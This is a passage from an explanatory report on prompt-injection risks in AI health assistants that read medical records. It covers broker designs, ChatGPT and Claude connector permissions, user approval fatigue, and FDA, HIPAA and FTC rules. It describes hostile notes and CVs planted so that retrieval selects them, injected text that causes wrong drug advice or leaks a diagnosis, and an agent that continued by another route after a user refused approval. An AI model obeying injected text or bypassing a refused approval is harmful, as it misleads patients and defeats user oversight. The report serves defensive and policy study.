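The broker limits how much health data an agent could obtain if something led it to ask, but it doesn't reduce the amount a well-behaved agent receives compared with open tools. The median amount per question was 934 characters through the broker, 666 through open tools, and 11,630 with the whole export.

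Someone who receives many averages and trends may be able to reconstruct much of the record, and a change in heart-rate data might suggest an illness even without exact numbers. The broker can cap the number of answers per day, but the study didn't test the cap or attempt a reconstruction.

### Accuracy gains and losses

On the researchers' own 100 questions about synthetic people, nine models averaged 97% accuracy with the broker, 83% with the whole export and 82% with open tools. The broker's advantage over the export shrank from 14 points to about 7 after the researchers excluded both runs that hit a length limit and a question whose scoring matched the broker's rule.

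They then used questions from PHIA (Personal Health Insights Agent), a public benchmark by other researchers. There the broker lost some of its advantage:

| Model | Own questions: export | Own questions: broker | PHIA: export | PHIA: broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 98% | 55% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 92% | 65% | 46% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 82% | 98% | 43% | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 96% | 100% | 65% | 45% |
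| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98% | 100% | 67% | 52% |
| All nine models | 83% | 97% | 56% | 50% |

These PHIA figures cover questions the broker should have been able to answer. In 84% of runs on questions outside its abilities, it correctly reported that it couldn't answer, compared with 48% for the export.

Many of the losses came from withholding too much. For questions about how many days the user had met a condition, the gate often released only yes or no. In other cases, the planner requested general heart-rate data when the grant covered only resting heart rate, so the gate denied the request. Kodathala and colleagues write that a response with too little information to answer the question is "not minimal, only unhelpful".

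They changed the broker so that it could release counts and suggest permitted alternatives, and later improved how it handled dates. On new PHIA questions, six open models then averaged 55% with either the broker or the export. When scored with PHIA's own answer key, which defines some periods and sleep measures differently, the models still did better with the export (47%) than with the broker (40%). The stronger open models also still did better with the export, probably because they could work out answers that the broker's eight operations don't cover.

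Restricting access helps weaker models with arithmetic but can limit the performance of stronger ones. A company might still accept that loss for an assistant that shares data with a coach or an employer, but the loss is harder to justify when a patient asks a capable model about her own data.

### Applying the broker to clinical notes

A broker would work well for lab results, since ordinary code could find the latest cholesterol value or calculate a trend. SMART scopes can already limit an app to lab results in some systems, and a broker could restrict it further by releasing only the trend.

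Clinical notes differ because much of their value is in the free text. AskWearables puts free text at the level that most grants in the study excluded. A broker that treated notes the same way would exclude planted passages, but also a doctor's explanation for stopping a drug. No typed query in the AskWearables catalog could recover that explanation.

A broker could give the assistant only the notes relevant to the patient's question. This reduces how much outside text the assistant reads, but an attacker can write a note about a topic the patient is likely to ask about. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same weakness in a recruitment tool that retrieves the best-matching CVs. An applicant can tailor a CV containing a prompt injection to the public job advertisement so that the tool selects it.

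A quarantined model could instead read each note and fill in fixed fields, such as the drug, whether the patient should take it, and a reason chosen from a list. This would remove commands before they reached the model that answers the patient. But a false conclusion could still get through as an entry in one of the fields, and it might look more reliable than the original note because any suspicious wording would be gone. The reason for a doctor's decision may also be too specific to appear on any list.

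The defense that checks clinical judgments against the patient's findings could fill part of this gap. A broker would handle numbers and restrict access, while the checker would examine the few notes needed to answer the question. Nobody appears to have tested that combination on connected records, and it would still have the checker's tendency to remove true specialist opinions.

### ChatGPT's move away from a separate health space

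OpenAI's first health product relied heavily on isolation. In January 2026, OpenAI stored health conversations, files and connected apps apart from other chats. Ordinary chats could not use health information or memories from the health space. Apps that the user had already connected to ChatGPT needed new permission to work with health data, and OpenAI required apps in the health space to collect only the data they needed.

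This separation removed many ways for private data to leak. An attacker who used a hostile note to take control of a health conversation could not normally reach the user's work email or shared documents from it. Data could still leak through web search and outside apps such as Instacart, which the health space offered. The isolation was one-way, since health conversations could use context from ordinary chats. It also did not protect against wrong advice inside the health space.

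OpenAI dropped the arrangement because more than 70% of early users' health-related conversations took place outside the health space. OpenAI gave the example of someone looking for recipes who wants ChatGPT to remember a food allergy. Since July 2026, ChatGPT can use connected health data in any conversation, with the user's permission. A spokesperson said in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* that users can combine that data with other apps and connectors.

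The change makes the product more useful, but it also brings private data, outside text and ways to send information into the same conversation. OpenAI now relies more on permissions and on checks before each action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains the four settings:

| Setting | What ChatGPT may do |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks before reading data or making changes |
| Allow read actions | Reads without asking, but asks before making changes |
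| Allow low-risk actions | Takes low-risk actions without asking; may ask about or refuse riskier ones |
| Allow all actions | Takes any supported action without further approval |

At the July launch, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected health data, and users could turn off these requests by choosing "always allow". OpenAI says that new health connections since September default to "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user has changed the general setting for plugins. Most new users therefore probably don't approve each use of their record, although OpenAI doesn't specify whether reading medical data counts as low-risk.

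Before ChatGPT takes an action in another plugin that could disclose health data, a safeguard checks that the sharing matches the user's request, and ChatGPT may ask for confirmation. OpenAI marks the fourth setting as an elevated risk, which its *Elevated Risk labels* defines as a risk the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address.

The sharing check addresses the right problem, but outsiders can't tell how well it works. OpenAI says its own red teams, who attack a product to find weaknesses, test these safeguards with connected health information, but its announcement and help pages don't include the results. Searches also found no independent test of how often the check stops a disclosure caused by text in a record. If a model decides whether an action matches the request, injected text might influence that decision too. OpenAI's documents don't explain whether the checking software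 reads the record.

A user can restore some of the old separation by creating a project whose memories stay inside it. Early users' old health chats remain in such a project. Outside these projects, conversations that use health data can create memories for later chats, though ChatGPT doesn't create memories directly from synced records. A false claim could therefore persist if the assistant repeated it in a conversation and then saved it to memory.

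### Narrow and broad tools in Claude

Claude's HealthEx connector has separate tools for retrieving medications, lab results, vital signs, allergies, immunizations, conditions and care plans. If Claude uses only the lab tool to answer a question about cholesterol, it won't read a malicious passage in a visit note.

However, the connector also has a tool for health records in general and another that searches all the data. The model can call these broader tools, so the narrow ones allow minimum-necessary access but don't enforce it. The category restrictions that users can set are a firmer limit.

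Anthropic tells users to connect only services from developers they trust. It doesn't control which tools those developers offer, and it warns that it can't verify whether the tools will work as intended or stay the same. A user who approves a narrow HealthEx tool is therefore relying on HealthEx not to expand it. Anthropic has published more detail about permissions for its browser extension, and its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes approving a single action as the safest option. No outside test appears to have measured how well the HealthEx connector's limits withstand injected text.

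### Whether people check what they approve

Many of these designs ask the user to confirm when the software can't decide. This works only if people read the request and can recognize a bad one. There is reason to doubt that they do, though most of the evidence comes from programmers rather than patients.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. Missing or inadequate user review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the request lacked information the user needed, for example by showing a command but not the files it would change. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often approval prevents harm. They suggest that frequent and unclear requests lead people to stop reviewing them.

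*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. A patient who refuses to share a lab result might face the same uncertainty if the assistant then offers to send a summary.

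Asking for approval less often could help. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a system that tied each approval to an action's actual effects needed an average of 0.75 requests per harmless AgentDojo task, and the agent completed all 97 tasks. But the approvers were simulated, and the researchers had to assume how quickly people would tire of requests. They concluded that fewer requests help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter.

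For health data, the content of an approval request matters as much as the number of requests. A user has a fair chance of stopping a disclosure if the approval card names an unfamiliar recipient. But if the recipient is her own coach and the message contains one false sentence about her recovery, she can catch it only by reading the whole message and knowing that the sentence is wrong. She may not recognize an error in a summary of her medical record. Even physicians noticed almost none of the missing diagnoses when they reviewed summaries from a manipulated model.

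Researchers have begun to study approval with people instead of simulations. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using four versions of an approval screen that showed different amounts of information about an action and its consequences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared individual approval, automatic approval and rules that participants set beforehand, as people supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day. Participants in both studies knew that their job was to review the assistant's actions, so they may have been more careful than someone who just wants to send her coach a training summary.

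## What FDA premarket cybersecurity rules ask for and which products they cover

Developers can choose whether to adopt most of the defenses described so far. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence of security before a product goes on sale, but only if the product is a medical device. The agency hasn't settled whether the most widely used connected health assistants are devices.

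### What section 524B requires

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect the following March. It is binding law, and it applies to what it calls cyber devices. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines a cyber device as a medical device that meets three conditions:

- It includes software that the maker has validated, installed or authorized.
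- It can connect to the internet.
- It has technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

The FDA interprets the second condition broadly. A USB port is enough to meet it, even if the maker never intended anyone to connect the device. An assistant that fetches medical records online would meet all three conditions if it were a medical device.

A company that applies to sell a cyber device has three main duties under the U.S. Code:

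1. It must submit a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after sale, including a process for coordinating disclosure with the people who report them.
2. It must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. It must also release patches, on a regular schedule for known unacceptable vulnerabilities and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.
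3. It must provide a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the product.

The first duty addresses a problem that arose when Doctronic's system twice closed Mindgard's report about the medical chatbot. A company with a working disclosure plan should have someone assess such a report.

Section 524B imposes these duties only when a device needs an application to FDA. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* lists five types of application, including the 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A device sold before the law took effect is covered only when its maker applies to change the device.

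### The guidance now in force

The FDA explains how companies can meet these duties in non-binding guidance. The current edition, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), dates from 3 February 2026 and replaced one from June 2025. It refers throughout to the quality-management rules for device makers that took effect on 2 February 2026.

In FDA guidance, "should" means a recommendation, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. But FDA reviewers use the guidance when they assess applications, so companies have good reason to follow it. In one example, a company applies to sell alarm software for a nursing station, but the software lacks the encryption needed to protect it from a recently discovered threat. The FDA would probably refuse clearance if the company couldn't supply adequate evidence of safety.

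The guidance covers more products than section 524B does. It applies to any device with software, including devices that never connect to a network or need no application. The FDA says its security objectives apply to devices containing AI, but its recommendations never mention prompt injection. The right-hand column of this table therefore applies them to an assistant that reads health records:

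| Part of the guidance | What the FDA recommends | Applied to injected text |
|---|---|---|
| Secure development | Consider security from design to retirement | Decide early which outside text the model needs |
| Threat modeling | Look for threats across the whole system | Treat letters, notes and portal messages as possible attacks |
| Architecture views | Diagram each connection and how an attack could harm many patients | Trace text from the clinic through the aggregator to the model |
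| Security controls | Cover eight areas, including authorization, data integrity and logging | Restrict tools and log which notes the model read |
| Interoperability | Assess the risks of exchanging data with other systems | Include the records system and every connector |
| Bill of materials | List components, their support status and known vulnerabilities | Identify connector software that has a known flaw |
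| Testing | Try misuse, unexpected inputs and attacks by skilled testers | Place hostile passages in synthetic records |
| Monitoring after sale | Track vulnerabilities, release patches and retest | Test again as attacks improve |

### Where the guidance would help

The FDA's threat modeling recommendations cover connected records most clearly. The FDA recommends that companies assume an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter the messages on it. It also lists electronic medical records among the connections whose risks companies should assess. A company that followed this advice but trusted all the text in an imported note would leave an obvious gap in its threat model.

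The FDA also advises companies to consider how easily someone could exploit a weakness, rather than estimate the likelihood of an attack from past incidents. Companies may also assume the worst case. Under the guidance, a company couldn't treat the lack of disclosed attacks through health connectors as proof of low risk.

The FDA expects attackers to get better, over a product's life, at exploiting any weakness a tester can exploit today. The Google DeepMind experiment with agent swarms supports this expectation.

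The FDA recommends least privilege, which means giving each user and software function only the access needed for its task. In its example, someone who steals a patient's login should not be able to change medication doses. Under the same principle, an assistant that only explains lab results would not have access to a prescribing tool.

Penetration testing could fill some of the gaps in the public evidence. The FDA wants test reports to describe the testers' independence and expertise, the scope and length of the testing, the methods and the findings. If an outside firm did the testing, the company should submit the firm's original report. FDA review would let a regulator see results like those of OpenAI's unpublished red-team tests, although they might not be made public.

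Data checks would help less. The FDA recommends that companies check that nobody has altered incoming data in transit, that it is well formed and, where appropriate, that values fall within safe limits. This could stop a forged message or an insulin dose outside safe limits. But the FDA acknowledges that cryptographic checks "do not verify data validity". A signed, well-formed note that wrongly tells a patient not to worry would pass these checks.

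### Where the guidance fits poorly

The guidance focuses on patient harm, which it defines as injury or damage to health, including death. In a footnote, the FDA says it generally doesn't consider the loss of confidential health information a direct effect on safety and effectiveness, and leaves protecting that information to HIPAA and other laws. A company should still protect data whose disclosure could injure someone, such as the keys that control access to a device.

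If injected text made an assistant give wrong advice about a drug, the guidance would cover the harm, but it would mostly not cover the harm from emailing a diagnosis to a stranger. The FDA's recommended access limits do least to prevent wrong advice, so a company could follow those recommendations well and still leave the most relevant harm largely unaddressed.

Patching also works poorly for prompt injection. A company can patch a connector that leaks login tokens, but prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The FDA accepts that no device can be completely secure. If a company can't remove a weakness, it can add outside safeguards or pass some of the risk to users, provided they can manage it, which patients can't do if they are unable to tell whether a note is false.

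Section 524B requires the company to patch any "known unacceptable vulnerability". It is unsettled whether a model's general susceptibility to injected text would count as one, or as a remaining risk that the company may accept and disclose.

The guidance also asks for less documentation for software changes it considers generally unlikely to affect cybersecurity, such as an algorithm change that leaves the architecture, software structure and connections unchanged. Replacing one language model with another could fit that description, even though an injected instruction that usually fails on one model may usually work on another.

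The FDA can still consider any known security concern when it reviews a change to a device. Its device center recognizes that generative AI-enabled devices can evolve through changes to their models, prompts, retrieval methods and guardrails, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### What the FDA's AI documents add

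In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. Its cybersecurity section lists threats specific to AI, including data poisoning (tampering with training data) and model evasion (designing an input to mislead the model). Model evasion is the closest to prompt injection, which the list doesn't name. The draft is a proposal for public comment, and even final guidance would only make recommendations.

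The FDA does name prompt injection in a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices cleared. The paper proposes ten areas in which companies might test a generative AI device before sale, and two of them bear directly on injected text:

- **Staying within scope.** Testers would try prompt injection, other hostile prompts and emotional manipulation. A device would also fail by refusing too many legitimate requests.
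- **Acting as an agent.** Testers would check whether the device recognizes errors from its tools and stops for human approval before irreversible actions.

In the first area, Innolitics lists prompt injection alongside emotional manipulation and conversations that gradually drift off topic, both of which are attacks or failures within a chat. Its summary doesn't mention hostile text in a medical record, so a company might conclude that it only needs to test what users type, which would miss the attacks most relevant to a connected record.

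The FDA proposes to evaluate the finished product as patients or clinicians would use it, not just the underlying model. This matters because a model's resistance to attack depends heavily on its setting.

Many companies build on a model they don't control. The paper therefore suggests that model developers could give the FDA confidential files about their models, which device companies could cite in applications. Innolitics reports that these files might describe guardrails, known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. Submitting them would be voluntary, and the FDA asks how to make them useful when developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

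None of this is policy yet. FDA's web page for the discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal authority to carry out the paper's ideas. Comments closed on 19 October. The law firm Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. Its *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later.

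### Wellness products

Under the law, a product is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or function. In 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from this definition, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease.

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, explains this exclusion and adds a policy of not regulating other low-risk wellness products. The policy covers products for fitness, sleep, stress or weight management. These products may refer to a disease such as type 2 diabetes, but only to say that a healthy lifestyle may reduce its risk or help someone live with it.

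The FDA doesn't treat a product as low risk if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could endanger people without specific controls. These criteria don't mention cybersecurity. In one example, the FDA acknowledges that an exercise tracker may be inaccurate but still considers its software outside the definition of a device. The FDA probably also wouldn't review a running coach that reads workout titles, like the one in the *AskWearables* tests, even if injected text could lead it to recommend hard training to an injured runner.

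A product loses the policy's protection if it provides treatment guidance, diagnostic thresholds or alerts that call for specific clinical action. It can suggest seeing a health professional about an unusual reading, as long as it doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal. A product outside the policy isn't automatically a device, because the FDA still has to consider its intended use.

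### Decision support for clinicians

Congress also excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets this exclusion. Software has to meet all four conditions:

- It doesn't analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's history or a treatment guideline.
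- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the first condition, which Kearns's medical report application would fail because it compares X-rays. The fourth condition is the hardest for a language model to meet. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the more the software is a "black box" to clinicians, the more likely the FDA is to call it a device.

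The fourth condition relies on clinicians to catch bad advice, and injected text weakens that safeguard. An assistant could cite a false consensus note as the basis for its recommendation, and a doctor who opened the note might see an ordinary clinical opinion. If the assistant left out a diagnosis, the doctor would see nothing on the screen to question.

### Three products compared

The rules affect three kinds of assistant differently:

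| Product | Likely status | Section 524B |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat assistant linked to medical records | Unsettled | Applies only if it is a device and its maker has to file an application |
| Cleared glucose app with an AI feature | The app is a device, but the AI feature may not be | Applies to applications filed since March 2023 |
| Hospital assistant for clinicians | Excluded if it meets all four conditions, otherwise probably a device | Applies only if it is a device and its maker has to file an application |

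**The consumer assistant** is the least settled case. Someone who asks ChatGPT or Claude about her cholesterol may get an answer about heart disease and statins, which goes well beyond wellness. The decision-support exclusion doesn't apply either, because it covers advice to professionals. The training organization CITI Program says decision support for patients and caregivers is "generally device territory".

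But intended use still matters. OpenAI says its health feature is not for diagnosis or treatment, and a general assistant also does non-medical tasks such as writing emails and planning holidays. The FDA could decide that what the product does in practice outweighs the disclaimer. The FDA's discussion paper left open which generative AI functions are devices. Covington calls this a critical threshold question for many developers and notes that some AI agents may fall outside device regulation.

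The connector that supplies the record is more likely to fall outside the rules, because Congress excluded software that only transfers, stores or displays lab results and related findings without interpreting them. An attack could therefore pass through several products that the FDA doesn't review.

**The glucose app** is a much clearer case. The FDA says continuous glucose monitors are not wellness products, and an app that uses their readings to recommend an insulin dose would be a device. It would also be a cyber device, because the FDA counts Bluetooth as the ability to connect to the internet. If its AI feature reads meal notes or doctors' letters before suggesting a dose, the company should include that text in its threat model.

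The AI feature's regulatory status is less certain if it only suggests recipes. An app can combine device functions with functions the FDA doesn't regulate, but the FDA warns that an attacker could use an unregulated function to affect a regulated one, so the company should consider the security of both. For example, a recipe chatbot that can change the app's insulin settings is a security problem for the whole product.

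Such an app could follow the design of a product from the company UpDoc, which Innolitics reports the FDA cleared in December 2025. The product uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the medical response. Text that misled the model could not change the protocol, but the model might still pass false information to it. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, wrote after the August discussion paper that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". That seems to conflict with the Innolitics report, unless UpDoc had clearance but hadn't yet started selling the product.

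Whether **the hospital assistant** qualifies for the exclusion depends on its design. A tool that finds relevant notes and shows a doctor the guideline behind each suggestion has a reasonable claim to it, but one that analyzes scans does not. An assistant that submits orders by itself does more than make recommendations, so it probably doesn't qualify either, though the FDA has not yet explained how it will treat agents that combine several functions.

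### What HIPAA and the FTC require

Products outside FDA review may still come under privacy law. HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals and other covered organizations to assess risks to electronic health information and protect its confidentiality, integrity and availability. A hospital that gives an assistant access to patient records should therefore consider injected text among those risks. The rule doesn't specify how to test for it or address whether the assistant's medical advice is sound.

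The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers many independent apps that fall outside HIPAA. It applies to companies that offer personal health records, meaning electronic records that can draw on several sources and are managed mainly for the individual. It also covers some companies that work with them. A consumer assistant that gathers clinic records and fitness data appears to fit this definition, but whether a general chatbot does is unsettled.

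If someone acquires identifiable health information from such a record without the authorization of the person it describes, the company must notify the people affected within 60 days. It must also notify the FTC and, in larger cases, the media. The rule covers unauthorized disclosures as well as break-ins, so it would probably apply if injected text made an assistant send a diagnosis to a stranger.

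The rule applies only after a breach. It doesn't require companies to test an assistant or restrict its tools beforehand, though the FTC can separately act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as false claims about security. If a false note changes the assistant's advice but no data leaves, the company has no breach to report.

### Should the FDA cover more assistants?

The best argument for wider coverage is that the same injected note can harm a patient whatever the legal status of the product that reads it. The current rules may give the least protection to the people who need it most. A doctor might spot a dangerous recommendation, but a patient often asks an assistant because she can't interpret the record herself. The FDA recognizes this difference in its discussion paper. Innolitics reports that the agency may consider errors more serious in products for patients, and that telling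 people to consult a doctor wouldn't make a directive answer less directive.

Many people ask ChatGPT about health, which adds to the concern. FDA review could require independent attack tests, a plan for handling vulnerability reports and a record of how companies responded. Companies can do all this voluntarily, but then they can choose which results to publish.

One argument against wider coverage is that reviewing every general assistant that answers medical questions could delay useful products or lead developers to block health questions altogether. Patients would then lose help with letters and lab results that they may struggle to get elsewhere. The FDA's leadership has also recently favored less regulation. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, described the January guidance on wellness and decision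 support as intended to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger, both lawyers, also find it unusual that the FDA made such substantial changes without inviting public comment.

Review before sale is also a poor fit for models that change quickly. Innolitics, a consultancy, argues that a premarket study captures one version of a model, tested months before launch, and that the study's cost can bankrupt a small company. It prefers lighter review before sale and continuous monitoring afterwards. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the issue, but part of its argument is supported by the fact that attackers have often broken prompt injection defenses that passed their original tests.

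Monitoring after sale would catch some problems that a premarket test missed, but it could easily overlook persuasive false notes, because the wrong advice they lead to often looks like an ordinary error. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks some of the FDA's ideas for this monitoring could require new legal powers. She adds that the FDA has offered to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for later data, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

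Extending the rules to more of these products would probably improve the evidence about them more than their ability to resist false medical claims. An FDA reviewer could insist that a company test its product with hostile notes and report the failure rate to the agency, but no available defense would let the company promise a rate of zero. The argument for regulation is therefore strongest for assistants that can prescribe, change a dose or send records elsewhere, because a company can limit the damage through design. It is weaker for assistants that only explain a record, although patients may rely on those explanations when deciding whether to take a drug or see a doctor.
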